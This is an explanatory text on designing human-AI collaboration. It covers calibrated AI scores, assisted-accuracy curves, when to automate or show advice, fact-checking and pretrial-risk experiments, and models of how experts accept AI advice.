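The formula for assisted accuracy needs two adoption rates for every kind of case, and those rates can shift with the expert's confidence, workload and experience. A department could instead show people the model's score and record how often they are right at each score. Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky build a full method on this idea in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (2025, revised August 2026). Two of them also worked on the radiology experiment.

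The central quantity is V(x), the probability that a person classifies a case correctly after seeing the score x. In this section, x is the score, not the case. The score must be calibrated, so that, for example, 70% of the scans that score 70% actually show pneumonia. A department with past scores and true diagnoses can calibrate the scores by replacing each raw score with the share of scans with that score that turned out positive.

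V(x) is therefore assisted accuracy averaged over all cases with the same score. If hazy scans and faint-lesion scans both score 60%, V has one value for both, even if the radiologist uses the advice well on one kind and badly on the other. A department can estimate a separate curve for each kind of scan, but it then needs more data.

To estimate V, the researchers display the score on every case and plot accuracy against it. They smooth the plot with local linear regression, which fits a short straight line around each score and gives the most weight to judgements with the nearest scores. This method doesn't require unaided answers or a theory of how people weigh advice.

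### When to automate and when to show the score

Without the expert, the model picks the more likely answer and is right with probability max(x, 1 − x). If we ignore the cost of the expert's time, automation is better wherever V(x) is below this probability. An ideal Bayesian reader is never less accurate than the model, so automation improves accuracy only where people misuse the score.

Suppose the scans fall into three bands:

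| Score shown | Share of scans | Model alone | Radiologist who sees the score, V(x) | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 40% | 90% | 84% | Model |
| 50% | 30% | 50% | 70% | Radiologist |
| 70% | 30% | 70% | 78% | Radiologist |

Automating every scan gives 72% accuracy, and having the radiologist read every scan with the score displayed gives 78%. Automating the 10% band and delegating the other two bands to her gives 0.4 × 0.90 + 0.3 × 0.70 + 0.3 × 0.78 = 80.4%.

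The department could also hide the scores on the delegated scans and tell the radiologist only that 60% of them show pneumonia, the average of the two bands. Her accuracy on these scans would then be V(0.6). With the scores displayed, it is the average of V(0.5) and V(0.7), which is 74%. Hiding the scores therefore helps only if V(0.6) is above 74%. This can't happen if V is convex, meaning that its curve never rises above a straight line drawn between any two of its points. If V(0.6) is 73%, hiding the scores lowers the system's accuracy to 79.8%.

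The same reasoning applies to any coarsening that replaces a group of scores with their average. If V is convex, this can only reduce accuracy or leave it unchanged. The result still holds when cases can be automated, because the best accuracy available at score x is then the maximum of V(x), x and 1 − x. The last two are linear, and the maximum of convex functions is convex.

V need not be convex. If a displayed 70% made the radiologist stop looking carefully, V(0.7) could drop so far that the curve bulged upwards in the middle. With V(0.6) at 76% and the other values as in the table, hiding the scores would raise the system's accuracy to 81.6%.

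An experiment with 150 loan specialists may be a real case of this. In *Calibrated Coarsening*, Dreyfuss and Hoong (2025) asked them to approve or reject applications. The specialists were 4 percentage points more accurate when told only whether the AI's score was above 50% than when they saw the score itself, which closed 40% of the gap to ideal decisions. But they knew nothing useful that the AI did not, so the lender could have gained the remaining 6 points or so by automating. "Above 50%" also reads like a recommendation, so the wording may have contributed to the improvement, along with the loss of detail.

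### The fact-checking experiment

Agarwal and colleagues tested their method on fact-checking, in two stages with different participants. The statements came from FEVEROUS, a database of claims written from Wikipedia pages and labelled true or false. After cleaning, 41,969 statements remained, of which 65.4% were true. The AI was OpenAI's GPT-4o without internet access. They asked it whether each statement was true or false, divided the probability it gave to "true" by the combined probability of "true" and "false", and calibrated the result.

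Stage 1, in July 2024, measured V. A sample of 1,501 people, chosen to resemble the US adult population, each judged 30 statements with the score displayed. They could search the web and earned 35 cents for each correct answer. They were also told the truth after every statement, which is feedback few radiologists get.

Participants were right 73.5% of the time and the AI alone 73.3%, but the gap between them varied widely with the AI's score. At a score of 50%, where the AI can only guess, participants were right 62% of the time. At scores below 33% or above 69%, they would have done better by copying the AI. A statistical test did not reject the hypothesis that V is convex.

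The researchers used this curve to derive the policies they would test. They registered the cut-offs in August 2024, before Stage 2 began, in an amendment to their analysis plan (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2024, *A Sufficient Statistic for Designing and Evaluating Human-AI Collaboration*). The amendment added a "stoplight" policy, which reduces the score to three levels, because it would be a harder test of the method than the four policies originally planned. In September, 2,000 new participants each judged 40 statements, eight under each policy in random order.

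| Policy | Scores automated | What people see on the other statements | Forecast from Stage 1 | Observed in Stage 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Automation, advice shown | Below 33% and above 69% | The score | 75.1% | 74.9% |
| Automation, no advice | Below 40% and above 67% | The average score of delegated statements, 57% | 74.8% | 74.7% |
| No automation, advice shown | None | The score | 73.5% | 72.3% |
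| Stoplight | None | One of three averages: 24%, 57% or 81% | 73.2% | 72.5% |
| No automation, no advice | None | The share of all statements that are true, 65% | 67.3% | 68.9% |

Every forecast was within 1.6 points of the result, and the policies ranked in nearly the predicted order. That is good accuracy for a curve measured under one policy and applied to four others. However, the misses are probably not all chance, since a joint test of the five forecasts gives a p-value of 0.01. The two policies with automation were also easier to forecast, because the AI's accuracy on the automated statements is known in advance, and errors in forecasting human answers affect only the share of statements that people judge.

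The forecasts were less accurate about the value of advice itself. Without automation, the forecast increase in accuracy from showing the score was 6.2 points, but the actual increase was 3.5. Anyone using V to decide whether an advice screen was worth building would have expected nearly twice the actual benefit.

### Advice on the delegated statements made little difference

Once the system had automated the confident cases, showing people the score on the rest added 0.2 points, a difference well within chance. The experiment was large enough to make a benefit of more than about 1 point unlikely. Overall accuracy here was almost the same whether the score was shown or hidden, which runs against the worry that displayed advice will disrupt a deferral system.

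V is nearly flat between scores of 33% and 69%, which explains the result. A person who is told "57%" for every delegated statement would learn little more from being told 45% for one and 65% for another. In the wildlife experiment, by contrast, participants saw only the AI's verdict on deferred images, with no sign that it was close to a coin toss. A calibrated score near 50% is less likely to mislead people than a bare verdict. But this can't be the whole explanation, because the radiologists also saw probabilities and still did worse when the AI gave an intermediate one.

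Hiding the score also saved human time. Averaged over all statements, including the automated ones, people spent about 20 seconds per statement with advice and 16 without, mainly because the policy without advice delegated fewer statements to people. The extra 0.2 points therefore required a quarter more human time.

If the law or the public requires a person to make every decision, advice matters more. People who judged every case were right 72.3% of the time with the score and 68.9% without it. A three-level stoplight version did as well as the full score.

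### Why people fell short of the AI

When the AI gave a confident score, participants would have done better by copying the AI, so they responded to it too little. We can't tell from V alone whether they distrusted the AI or trusted themselves too much, since either could produce the same curve.

Participants' stated certainty suggests the second cause. Of the statements they rated as definitely false, 29% were true, and 16% of those they rated as definitely true were false. To measure the two causes separately, Agarwal and colleagues used the Stage 2 participants who saw no scores to work out how informative people's own judgements were. They then estimated how the participants who saw scores combined them with judgements of that quality, and compared this with the statistically best combination.

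Accuracy would have risen by 1.7 points if people's overconfidence in their own judgement had been corrected, and by 0.1 points if their underuse of the AI's score had been. If they had used both their judgement and the score perfectly, it would have risen by 2.2 points.

In the earlier weighted equation, the fact-checkers put a weight of 1.6 on their own view and 0.8 on the AI's. For the earlier scan that the reader put at 70% and the model at 20%, those weights give 56%. The fact-checkers would keep the original diagnosis, as the radiologists would, but because of overconfidence rather than neglect of the AI. The researchers suggest that professionals may know their own abilities but distrust outside advice, while amateurs may misjudge their own abilities but trust outside advice. With one study of each group, this is only a hypothesis. The fact-checking analysis was also not registered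 in advance, and it assumes that all participants combined information by the same rule.

Seeing the AI's score also reduced participants' effort. They took 44.6 seconds per statement instead of 48.3 and consulted outside sources on 63.0% of statements instead of 69.4%. The reduction was largest when the AI was confident. In Stage 1, participants spent about 40% less time on a statement scored 100% than on one scored 50%.

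The researchers estimate that the lost effort made people's own judgement, before they took the score into account, only 0.1 points less accurate on average. For scores below 25% the loss was 2.7 points, but the AI would handle those statements under either automation policy. A stronger effect could have made V non-convex, and then hiding some scores would have helped.

The researchers built a statistical model that combined the AI's score with the answers people gave when shown that score, and it reached 75.3% accuracy. The policy that automates confident cases and shows people the score on the rest reached 74.9%. Assigning each statement to either the AI or a person therefore captured nearly all the accuracy that combining their judgments could have gained.

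### What unaided labels would have decided

The stoplight policy lets us compare a forecast based on unaided answers with the actual results when people saw advice. The approximate figures below are calculated from the reported averages.

| AI's score | AI alone | People without advice | People told the band's average, forecast from V | People told the band's average, observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
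| Below 40% | 76% | 61% | 73% | 73% |
| 40% to 67% | about 59% | 64% | 64% | about 63% |
| Above 67% | 81% | 74% | 79% | 78% |

The unaided labels underestimate assisted accuracy by 12 points in the bottom band and 4 points in the top one, while V is within about a point in every band. However, the unaided labels lead to the same routing as the observed accuracies, which is to automate the top and bottom bands and delegate the middle one to people. The errors occur in the bands where the AI is more accurate than people, whether or not they see its advice. In the middle band, advice changes people's accuracy very little.

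The unaided labels are especially poor in the bottom band because people without advice knew that about two-thirds of all statements were true but couldn't tell that the ones in this band were mostly false. People who saw a message of "24%" had that information.

The protection is weak because advised people are within 3 points of the AI's accuracy in both outer bands. If the organisation counts an automated verdict as worth 4 points less than a human one of the same accuracy, perhaps for legal reasons, the AI's figures for those bands fall to 72% and 77%. Advised people, at 73% and 78%, are then the better choice in both. A policy fitted on unaided labels would still automate both bands, because it would compare the AI with unaided accuracies of 61% and 74%.

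These figures are also averages over wide score bands. Near a cut-off, the two kinds of label could differ for some statements, but this would have little effect on accuracy because the person and the AI are almost equally accurate there. A policy that also used a statement's content, for example by sending sport to people and chemistry to the AI, would need assisted accuracy by topic, which the experiment doesn't report.

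### Whether V depends on the policy

The method depends on the assumption that V stays the same when the disclosure policy changes. A message of "70%" must produce the same accuracy whether every statement behind it scored 70%, or half scored 50% and half 90%. Accuracy must also be the same whether the message is a number, a colour or a sentence. The researchers expressed every message as a probability, so they did not test the effect of wording.

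The assumption does allow accuracy on a given set of statements to change with the policy, and an appendix to the paper uses this to criticise standard deferral methods. If a system may automate only verdicts of "true", the best policy automates statements scored above 58% and gives the rest to people without showing them the score. In Stage 2, people who saw no advice were right on 61.2% of those remaining statements, which a standard deferral method would use as its forecast. But those people believed that 65% of the statements they were reading were true. Under the new policy, they would know that the AI had removed the statements most likely to be true, and would say "true" less often. Evaluating V at the lower share of true statements gives a forecast of 65.3%.

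The 4.1-point gap arises even though nobody sees a score, so unaided labels can be wrong even for silent deferral. Neither forecast has been checked, because this policy was not among the five in Stage 2. The higher forecast also holds only if people know how the mix has changed. The galaxy participants, who were not told that their mix was skewed, did worse on it than expected.

When a person's information overlaps with the AI's, the assumption can fail badly. Suppose someone knows exactly what the AI knows and is shown "50%" for every statement in a group. If the statements all scored 50%, she can only guess, so her accuracy is 50%. If the group is a mixture of statements scored 0% and 100%, she already knows which is which, so her accuracy is 100%. The assumption does hold for people whose information is independent of the AI's, even if they give the two the wrong weights or try less hard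 when the score is near 0% or 100%.

In the experiment, people's unaided judgements overlapped only slightly with the AI's scores, with a correlation of 0.20 among false statements and 0.13 among true ones. This overlap probably explains why people without advice beat the 67.3% accuracy that V predicted, since statements that were easy for the AI tended to be somewhat easier for them too. They reached 68.9%, about a quarter of the way from that forecast to the 73.5% reached by people who saw scores. With complete overlap, the two groups would have been equally accurate. Two radiologists' readings of the same X-ray, or a radiologist's and a model's, may overlap much more than a web search and GPT-4o's memory.

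The policy that automates confident scores and shows the others gives a more favourable test. Participants under it saw only scores between 33% and 69%, whereas those in Stage 1 saw the full range. If seeing only uncertain scores had changed how people used the AI, the forecast should have failed, but overall accuracy was within 0.2 points of the forecast. People judged about 45% of the statements, so their own accuracy was within roughly half a point of what was forecast.

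Each participant in that test judged only eight statements per policy and was told that each block used a different AI fact-checker, so there was little time to learn new habits. The test also left out deferral notices and advice shown on only some cases, both of which changed people's behaviour in the experiments of the previous section. A V measured with the score always displayed may therefore not apply to a system that adds a notice or withholds some scores.

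Accuracy at a given score could also depend on who decides to display the advice. In *Should I stay or should I show?*, Giacchetta, Bogani and colleagues (2026) ran two studies, with 545 participants in total, in which either the participant or a learned policy chose when to reveal the AI's advice. When judging whether emails were fraudulent, participants followed 96% of the advice they had asked for and 85% of the advice they hadn't. On a picture-labelling task they followed 93% and 91%, a difference that could be due to chance. People tend to ask when they are unsure, so some of the difference on emails may be due to when they asked rather than how they felt about unrequested advice. Either way, an accuracy curve estimated under one arrangement would be a poor predictor of accuracy under the other on emails.

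People may also read meaning into the choice of what they are shown. *Algorithmic Feature Highlighting for Human-AI Decision-Making* (2026) studies systems that select which facts to show a decision-maker, and concludes that the best design becomes more complex once people also interpret why they are seeing those facts.

Another appendix to the fact-checking paper considers a designer who relies on how people respond to the AI's scores when that response can change. Because people underuse the AI, the designer might exaggerate its scores, for example by displaying 100% whenever the true score is 75% or more. If people kept reacting to the displayed scores as they did in Stage 1, their accuracy would be 74.7%. Once they learned what the scores really meant, it would be 73.3%, slightly lower than with true scores. These figures are also calculations and were not tested on participants.

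### Reusing V for a better model

Assisted answers normally apply to only one model, so a department that replaces its model has to collect them again. V can avoid this if people respond to a calibrated 60% in the same way whichever model produced it. The department can then keep the old curve, run the new model on a sample of cases, and count how often each score occurs.

Agarwal and colleagues did this for GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading OpenAI model of mid-2026, on 5,000 of the statements. They asked Sol directly for a probability, with and without web access, and combined its calibrated scores with the V they had measured in 2024.

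| AI | AI alone | People judge everything, score shown | Best policy with automation | Share delegated to people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, as in the experiment | 73.3% | 74.1% | 75.7% | 45.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, no web access | 80.4% | 78.3% | 81.1% | 14.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, web access | 86.4% | 83.0% | 86.7% | 13.9% |

With GPT-4o, delegating the uncertain statements to people raised accuracy by more than 2 points over full automation. With Sol and web access, it raises accuracy by less than half a point, although people still receive one statement in seven. Most of those statements have AI scores close to 33% or 69%, where people and the AI are about equally accurate. Any realistic charge for people's time would outweigh the gain from delegating them.

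Requiring a person to judge everything also works less well with Sol, the better model. People who saw every score from GPT-4o were slightly more accurate than the AI, but with Sol they would be 3.4 points less accurate than the AI, because Sol gives confident scores more often and people override those scores too readily.

Only the distribution of scores is new in this exercise. The human data in each forecast comes from people who saw GPT-4o's scores in July 2024. Agarwal and colleagues originally planned such simulations only for AIs less capable than GPT-4o.

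V may not carry over to the version with web access. Participants' main advantage over GPT-4o was that they could look things up, and they reported using outside sources on 64% of statements. Sol can search too, so the statements it remains unsure about are likely to be ones that a search doesn't settle. People may do worse on those than the 62% they managed when GPT-4o was at 50%. If so, the projection overstates what they would add.

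Label errors add further uncertainty to the result. The researchers checked 20 statements on which Sol disagreed with the database and judged the label wrong or ambiguous in 12 of them. If that proportion held for all its apparent errors, Sol would be wrong on only about 5% of statements. Some of the cases assigned to people in the projection would then have unreliable labels, which neither a person nor a better model could reliably match.

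## Predicting when an expert will accept advice

To measure assisted accuracy directly, a department has to collect new answers from radiologists who see the AI's score and check each answer against the truth. A department with years of unaided answers could instead combine them with a model of how its radiologists respond to advice. It would then predict a radiologist's assisted accuracy from how often she is right alone, how often the AI is right, and how likely she is to accept a prediction that contradicts her.

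### The expected team loss

*The Value of AI Advice*, by Wolczynski and colleagues, contains a full version of this method. The radiologist reads the scan alone and records a diagnosis and how confident she is in it. A separate "discretion model" uses her confidence and the AI's displayed confidence to predict a, the probability that she would accept the AI's diagnosis if it contradicted hers. This is the adoption rate, predicted case by case. The expected loss from showing her a contradicting prediction is

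expected team loss = a · L(advice) + (1 − a) · L(own) + α

L(advice) is the expected loss if the AI's diagnosis becomes the final answer, L(own) is the expected loss if the expert's own diagnosis does, and α is the loss from the time she spends weighing the contradiction between them. If the system withholds the AI's diagnosis, the expected loss is L(own), so it shows the diagnosis only when doing so brings the expected loss below L(own).

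The radiologist in the earlier example is right on 95% of the scans she feels sure about and 55% of the rest, while the model is right on 80% of both. On one scan, she feels unsure and answers "no pneumonia", but the model predicts "pneumonia". The chance that only the model is right on such a scan is 0.80 × 0.45 = 0.36, and the chance that only she is right is 0.20 × 0.55 = 0.11. Given that they disagree, the model is right with probability 0.36/0.47, or 77%. Her expected error is therefore 0.77 if the system withholds the prediction. If she accepts contradicting advice 60% of the time when unsure, and α is 0.05, showing the prediction lowers the expected loss to 0.6 × 0.23 + 0.4 × 0.77 + 0.05, or about 0.50. If she had felt sure, the model would have had only a 17% chance of being right, and the system should have withheld the prediction.

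When there are two possible diagnoses and both kinds of error cost the same, the rule simplifies. With p as the probability that the contradicting advice is right, the system should show it when

a · (2p − 1) > α

The acceptance probability a affects whether to show a given prediction only if the policy counts the time the expert spends on advice that contradicts her. If it doesn't, advice is worth showing exactly when it is more likely right than wrong, however rarely she accepts it.

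The value of p must account for her own answer. Wolczynski and colleagues estimate the true label from the features of the case alone, which would put p at 80% instead of 17% for the scan she feels sure about. If she accepted 30% of contradicting advice on such scans, the system would calculate that showing the advice reduces the loss by 0.13, when it would actually increase the loss by 0.25. Their training procedure partly protects against this error because it scores candidate advice against the expert's recorded answers and favours advice that lowers the team's loss.

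Their system never automates a decision, so the acceptance model has to be adapted for deferral. A deferral policy chooses before the radiologist has read the scan, so it must average over her likely answers and confidence levels. If this radiologist never accepts contradicting advice when she feels sure, her average accuracy is the 82.5% found earlier, and the policy correctly defers to her rather than to the model. The policy needs only unaided answers with confidence ratings and an acceptance rate for each confidence level, not assisted accuracy figures.

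### Training the model for the person it advises

An acceptance model can also change what the advising model learns. Wolczynski, Saar-Tsechansky and Wang (2022) present an earlier version of the method in *Learning to Advise Humans in High-Stakes Settings*. Because the advising model's errors do harm only when the expert accepts them, this version weights the model's loss on each case by the probability of acceptance. Of the models a developer is choosing from, the one with the lowest weighted loss is by definition at least as good for the team as the one that is most accurate on its own.

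This weighting helps only if the choice of models is limited. A model flexible enough to give the best answer on every case would give the same answers under either loss. The method of Wolczynski and colleagues produces a short list of if-then rules, which can't fit every case well, so the weighting shifts errors toward cases where the expert would have ignored the advice anyway.

The 2022 version shows advice only if the predicted acceptance is at least 50%. This threshold withholds some very useful advice. A prediction that is 90% likely to be right and 40% likely to be accepted would lower the expected error by 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.32, before subtracting α. The later version drops the threshold and compares expected losses. It also lets acceptance depend on the displayed confidence, so training favours rules that are both accurate and convincing. The displayed confidence is the share of past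 cases covered by the rule on which its answer was right, so the system cannot persuade the expert simply by inflating the number.

### Tests on simulated experts

Wolczynski and colleagues tested the later version on heart disease diagnoses, loan applications and a fictional dataset of employees leaving a company, using only simulated experts. Some experts were always right on cases that were hard for a simple model and right 60% of the time on the rest. Others were right 60% of the time for one group, such as patients under 50, and 95% of the time for everyone else. Their confidence either tracked their accuracy with a fixed error or depended on a feature such as the patient's gender.

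To simulate whether an expert accepts advice, the researchers used a formula that had fitted real people's behaviour in earlier work, but they chose the parameter values themselves. The simulated expert combines the two confidence levels to estimate how likely the advice is to be right. With the chosen values, an expert who thinks the advice is 60% likely to be right accepts it 82% of the time, and one who thinks it is 40% likely to be right accepts it 18% of the time.

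Across these settings, the selective advisor improved the expert's decisions or at least did not harm them, while a standard model that advised on every case often made them worse. In one heart disease setting, where the model was right 78% of the time and the simulated doctor 83%, constant advice reduced the value of the doctor's decisions even when contradictions carried no penalty.

A case study with a simulated doctor isolates the effect of the acceptance model. The doctor was right on 90% of men and 60% of women but was 97.5% confident about everyone, and each contradiction counted as a tenth of an error. Although most patients were men, 65% of the full method's contradicting advice was about women. The doctor was nearly twice as likely to accept the full method's advice on women as the standard model's. A version that assumed the doctor would accept all advice was also accurate on women,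 but it gave its advice with less confidence, so the doctor accepted it less often and it added less value.

Another case study weighted a missed diagnosis three times as heavily as a false alarm. The selective advisor reduced the loss per patient by the equivalent of 0.122 false alarms, compared with 0.002 for the standard model. But only 35% of the advice that contradicted the doctor was right, and the doctor made 17.6% more errors in total than when working alone. Almost all the extra errors were false alarms, which carried the lower weight. A hospital that set the wrong weights would get a lot of bad advice.

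These simulations can't show whether the acceptance model describes real experts, because the simulated experts behave as it assumes. Their acceptance depends on the two confidence levels and, in the second case study, on which diagnosis the advice supports. Their first judgements never change, and they respond to a prediction in the same way however many they have already seen. When the researchers added noise to the acceptance estimates, the benefit shrank as the estimates got worse, although the system still largely avoided harm. This tested the effect of imprecise estimates but didn't test what happens if people change their behaviour once the system starts withholding advice.

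### A large experiment with people

If contradicting a person has no downside, a system only needs to predict whether its advice is better than the person's own answer. Noti and Chen (2022) tested such a policy on 1,096 Mechanical Turk workers in *Learning When to Advise Human Decision Makers*. Each worker read descriptions of 50 real defendants and estimated the chance, in steps of 10%, that each defendant would commit a crime or miss a court date if released before trial.

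Participants always entered their own estimate first. The advising policy then predicted whether that estimate or a risk algorithm's estimate was closer to the truth, based on the case and both estimates. Noti and Chen had trained the policy on 6,250 human predictions from an earlier experiment. If the policy predicted that the algorithm's estimate was closer, the participant saw it and could revise their own. Otherwise, the participant's first estimate was final.

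| When participants saw the algorithm's estimate | Quadratic score | Linear score | Advice accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 0.719 | 0.560 | – |
| Always | 0.770 | 0.578 | 30.5% |
| On randomly chosen cases | 0.755 | 0.578 | 68.3% |
| When the learned policy chose to show it | 0.781 | 0.622 | 73.5% |
| Whenever it really was more accurate | 0.825 | 0.653 | 72.3% |

The outcome is 1 if the defendant broke the release terms and 0 if not, and the error is the distance between the estimate and the outcome. The linear score is 1 minus the error, and the quadratic score is 1 minus the squared error. Acceptance here means changing a first estimate that differed from the algorithm's to match it exactly.

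The learned policy showed advice on 37% of cases and chose correctly whether to show it 74.1% of the time. Participants under this policy significantly outperformed those who always saw advice, on both scores. They did about as well as the algorithm alone, which scored roughly 0.80 and 0.60. The last row shows how much more a perfect policy could gain, but such a policy would require knowing the outcomes in advance.

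The learned policy also changed which errors people made. If estimates above 30% count as "high risk", participants wrongly flagged 22.9% of the defendants who kept to their terms, compared with 38.0% under constant advice. But they missed 51.4% of those who broke their terms, compared with 41.8% under constant advice. On these figures, constant advice would have been better for a court that considered a missed violation more than about three times as bad as a false alarm.

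#### Acceptance changed when advice became selective

The difference in acceptance between constant and random advice is a serious problem for an acceptance model. Participants accepted random advice more than twice as often as constant advice, although the cases where it appeared were no easier or harder on average. Within the random group, people who happened to receive advice more often accepted less of it (correlation −0.23). Noti and Chen call this a scarcity effect but caution that their design can't establish why participants accepted constant advice so much less often.

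Suppose a hospital fits its acceptance model while showing every prediction and measures an acceptance rate of 31%. It then switches to random or selective display, and acceptance rises to 68%. If α is 0.10, the model will hide predictions with a 60% chance of being right, because their estimated value is 0.31 × 0.2 = 0.06, while their actual value is 0.68 × 0.2 = 0.14. The forecasts used for deferral will also be wrong. If the radiologist working alone is right on 75% of scans and the model on 60%, the predicted assisted accuracy is 70%, but the actual assisted accuracy is 65%.

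The hospital can't use a standard multiplier to correct for the effect of withholding advice on later acceptance, because that effect may differ between people. In the personal-finance experiment by Wolczynski and colleagues, withholding some advice raised later acceptance only among people who considered themselves experts. It is safest to measure acceptance while the system withholds advice as it will in use.

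#### First judgements changed too

The expected team loss also assumes that the person's first answer is the one she would have given without AI. Noti and Chen found that participants' first estimates moved towards the algorithm's, and moved most when they always saw its advice. People working without advice predicted a risk of zero in 10.5% of cases, and those predictions were more accurate than their average prediction. The algorithm never predicted zero, and people who always saw its estimates almost stopped predicting zero. Under the learned policy, participants still predicted zero in 11.0% of cases.

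In every advised group, participants' first estimates were at least as accurate as the algorithm's more often than those of people without advice. This may not reflect learning, because an estimate that copies the algorithm also meets that standard. Measured against what the defendants actually did, first estimates improved only slightly. A person who copies the algorithm contradicts it less often, so the team loses some of the independent judgement that made consulting her worthwhile.

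### Advice over a sequence of decisions

The cases so far have been independent of one another. In *Learning to Make Adherence-Aware Advice*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2023) study tasks in which one decision affects the next, such as driving. They model these tasks as a Markov decision process, a standard model in which each action earns a reward and leads to a new state with some probability. At every step, the machine either recommends an action or stays silent. They call silence "defer", although the human makes every decision.

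The central quantity is adherence, θ(s, m), the probability that the human takes the recommended action m in state s. If she doesn't take it, she chooses among the other actions in their usual proportions. For example, a driver might normally brake 30% of the time, steer 50% and continue 20%. If the machine recommends braking and θ is 0.9, she brakes 90% of the time, steers about 7% and continues about 3%. Adherence includes the times she would have braked anyway, so it is higher than the adoption rate, which here is (0.9 − 0.3)/0.7, or 86%.

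When decisions are made in sequence, the best recommendation depends on whether the expert will follow later advice. Suppose one treatment always works if the doctor also orders a follow-up, and never works otherwise. A simpler treatment works 70% of the time without a follow-up. If the doctor orders follow-ups only half the time even when advised to, the first treatment will work only 50% of the time, so the machine should recommend the simpler one. The first treatment would be better for a doctor who followed all the machine's advice.

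To prevent constant interruptions, the model can subtract a penalty β for each recommendation. Chen and colleagues prove that the machine then gives advice only when its best advice is worth at least β more, from that point on, than giving none. A user can instead limit the number of recommendations.

The guarantees concern how many rounds of the task it takes for the machine's advice to get close to the best possible. Let H be the number of decisions in a round, S the number of states, A the number of actions and ε the permitted shortfall in reward. If only adherence is unknown, the number of rounds in which the advice falls short by more than ε grows at most in proportion to H²S²A/ε², ignoring logarithmic factors. The algorithm starts by assuming perfect adherence and lowers its estimate as people ignore advice. If nothing is known in advance, a second algorithm can find good policies for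 every value of β at once, with a bound that grows as H⁵SA/ε². Halving ε quadruples either bound.

Both results require that the human's own policy stays fixed and that adherence depends only on the current state and recommendation, so they don't cover a person who follows advice less because the machine gives it too often. The tests used simulated players of a simple video game, who followed most advice 90% of the time and advice to make one risky move 70% of the time. These rates never changed. The machine learned to advise a reckless player mainly near walls and a cautious one mainly where there were points to collect.

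*When not to help* (Steyvers and Mayer, 2025) models a person's adherence to advice as changing with experience. Each piece of advice she didn't need lowers the probability that she follows the next one by 30%, and each useful piece closes 30% of the gap to full adherence. Someone who starts at 100% drops to 34% after three unneeded pieces and recovers to 54% after one useful piece. In a simulated run of 100 decisions, a policy that accounted for these changes led to 91% correct decisions, compared with 85% for constant advice and 77% for no advice.

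The advantage was smaller in their other simulations, at about 3 points over constant advice with the default settings. It disappeared when the person was right only 80% of the time on familiar cases, because advice was then useful often enough to give every time. The simulated AI is never wrong, so the model doesn't cover the harm from accepting bad advice. Steyvers and Mayer did not test the model on people, but a field study cited by Wolczynski and colleagues gives some support to the worry behind it. Professionals in two of the three radiology departments studied found weighing AI advice so demanding that they stopped using it.

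### When the saving in data is real

An acceptance model can need far less data than direct measurement. Suppose a department already knows that its radiologist is right on 75% of scans alone and its model on 60%, with independent errors. Suppose also that she accepts half of the advice that contradicts her. The department shows her the model's predictions on 200 scans. A direct estimate of her assisted accuracy from those 200 answers has a standard error of about 3.3 percentage points. The same scans produce about 90 contradictions, enough to estimate her acceptance rate with a standard error of about 5.3 points. The forecast multiplies that rate by the 15-point gap between her accuracy and the model's, so its standard error is only 0.8 points. The department can also record immediately whether she accepted a prediction, without waiting to find out who was right.

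Most of this advantage depends on her accepting correct and wrong advice equally often at any given pair of confidence levels. If the department has to estimate separate rates for correct and wrong advice, it also needs the true diagnoses, and the standard error rises to about 2.4 points. A single rate can also make useful advice look worthless. Suppose a prediction has a 50% chance of being right, and she would accept it 80% of the time if it is right and 40% if it is wrong. Showing it would raise her accuracy by 20 points, but a model that uses only her average acceptance rate of 60% would predict no gain.

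Berger and colleagues separate a person's general willingness to accept advice from their ability to tell good advice from bad. In the pooled data, people accepted 34% of correct advice and 20% of wrong advice, which implies a modest ability to tell the two apart and a clear tendency to reject both. Under standard signal detection theory, people with the same ability but no bias toward accepting or rejecting would have accepted about 58% of correct advice and 42% of wrong advice. The gain from advice would then have been roughly 7 points instead of 4.5. An acceptance model that includes only willingness would leave out people's ability to tell good advice from bad.

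A loss of effort doesn't show up in acceptance records either. A radiologist who knows that the system will show advice when she is probably wrong has a reason to look less carefully the first time. If her first-look accuracy drops from 75% to 70%, while the model stays at 60% and she still accepts half of all contradicting advice, her assisted accuracy will be 65% instead of the predicted 67.5%. If the prediction is already on the screen when she opens the scan, she gives no first answer, so there is no acceptance to record.

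Wolczynski and colleagues note that people's confidence helps predict whether they will accept advice, even though it is rarely an accurate guide to whether they are right. The radiologist's overconfidence therefore need not spoil an acceptance model, provided the department estimates her accuracy from her record and not from her ratings. But her ratings must vary with how confident she feels. She accepts 60% of contradicting advice when unsure and none when sure. If she starts entering "90%" for every scan to save time, the department will see only her average acceptance rate of about 40%. It will predict that she would be right on 77% of the scans with advice, and will give them to the model, which is right on 80%, although she would have been right on 82.5%.

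## What data are needed to estimate and maintain assisted accuracy

A radiologist who has read a scan with the model's prediction beside it can't reread it as if she hadn't seen the prediction. Each scan has two possible answers from her, one without advice and one with it, which statisticians call potential outcomes, but the hospital's records contain only one of them. Let Y(0) be 1 if she would be right on a scan without advice and 0 otherwise, and let Y(1) be the same for that scan with advice displayed. Unaided accuracy h0(x) is the average of Y(0) over scans like x, and assisted accuracy h1(x) is the average of Y(1) over those scans. Nobody can observe the difference between Y(0) and Y(1) for a single scan, but a department can estimate the two averages if the scans read with and without advice are otherwise alike.

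Two potential outcomes per scan are enough only if earlier advice does not affect later answers. *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (Wang and Baiocchi, 2026) lets each answer depend on the expert's whole history of seeing or not seeing advice. By the tenth scan there are 1,024 possible histories, and a study can compare only a few of them.

For each scan, the department needs the radiologist's answer, the true diagnosis, whether the screen displayed the model's prediction, and the probability that the system would display it. The department should also run the model and save its prediction when the radiologist won't see it. It can then compare scans with displayed and hidden predictions, separately for those the model got right and those it got wrong. This gives net adoption rates like those calculated earlier for the wildlife participants.

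### Why ordinary logs mislead

Suppose half of all scans are easy and half are hard. A radiologist working alone is right on 95% of the easy ones and 60% of the hard ones. Advice makes no difference on easy scans and raises her accuracy on hard ones to 65%, so displaying it everywhere would raise her overall accuracy from 77.5% to 80%. But the system displays it on 80% of hard scans and only 20% of easy ones. In the log, she is right on 71% of the scans with advice and 88% of those without. Comparing these two figures directly would make the advice appear to lower her accuracy by 17 points, because the scans with advice are mostly hard.

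Inverse-probability weighting repairs this if the system chose at random with known probabilities. If Z_i is 1 when the system displayed advice on scan i, Y_i is 1 when her answer was right, and p_i is the probability of display, the estimates over n scans are

h1 ≈ (1/n) · Σ Z_i · Y_i / p_i

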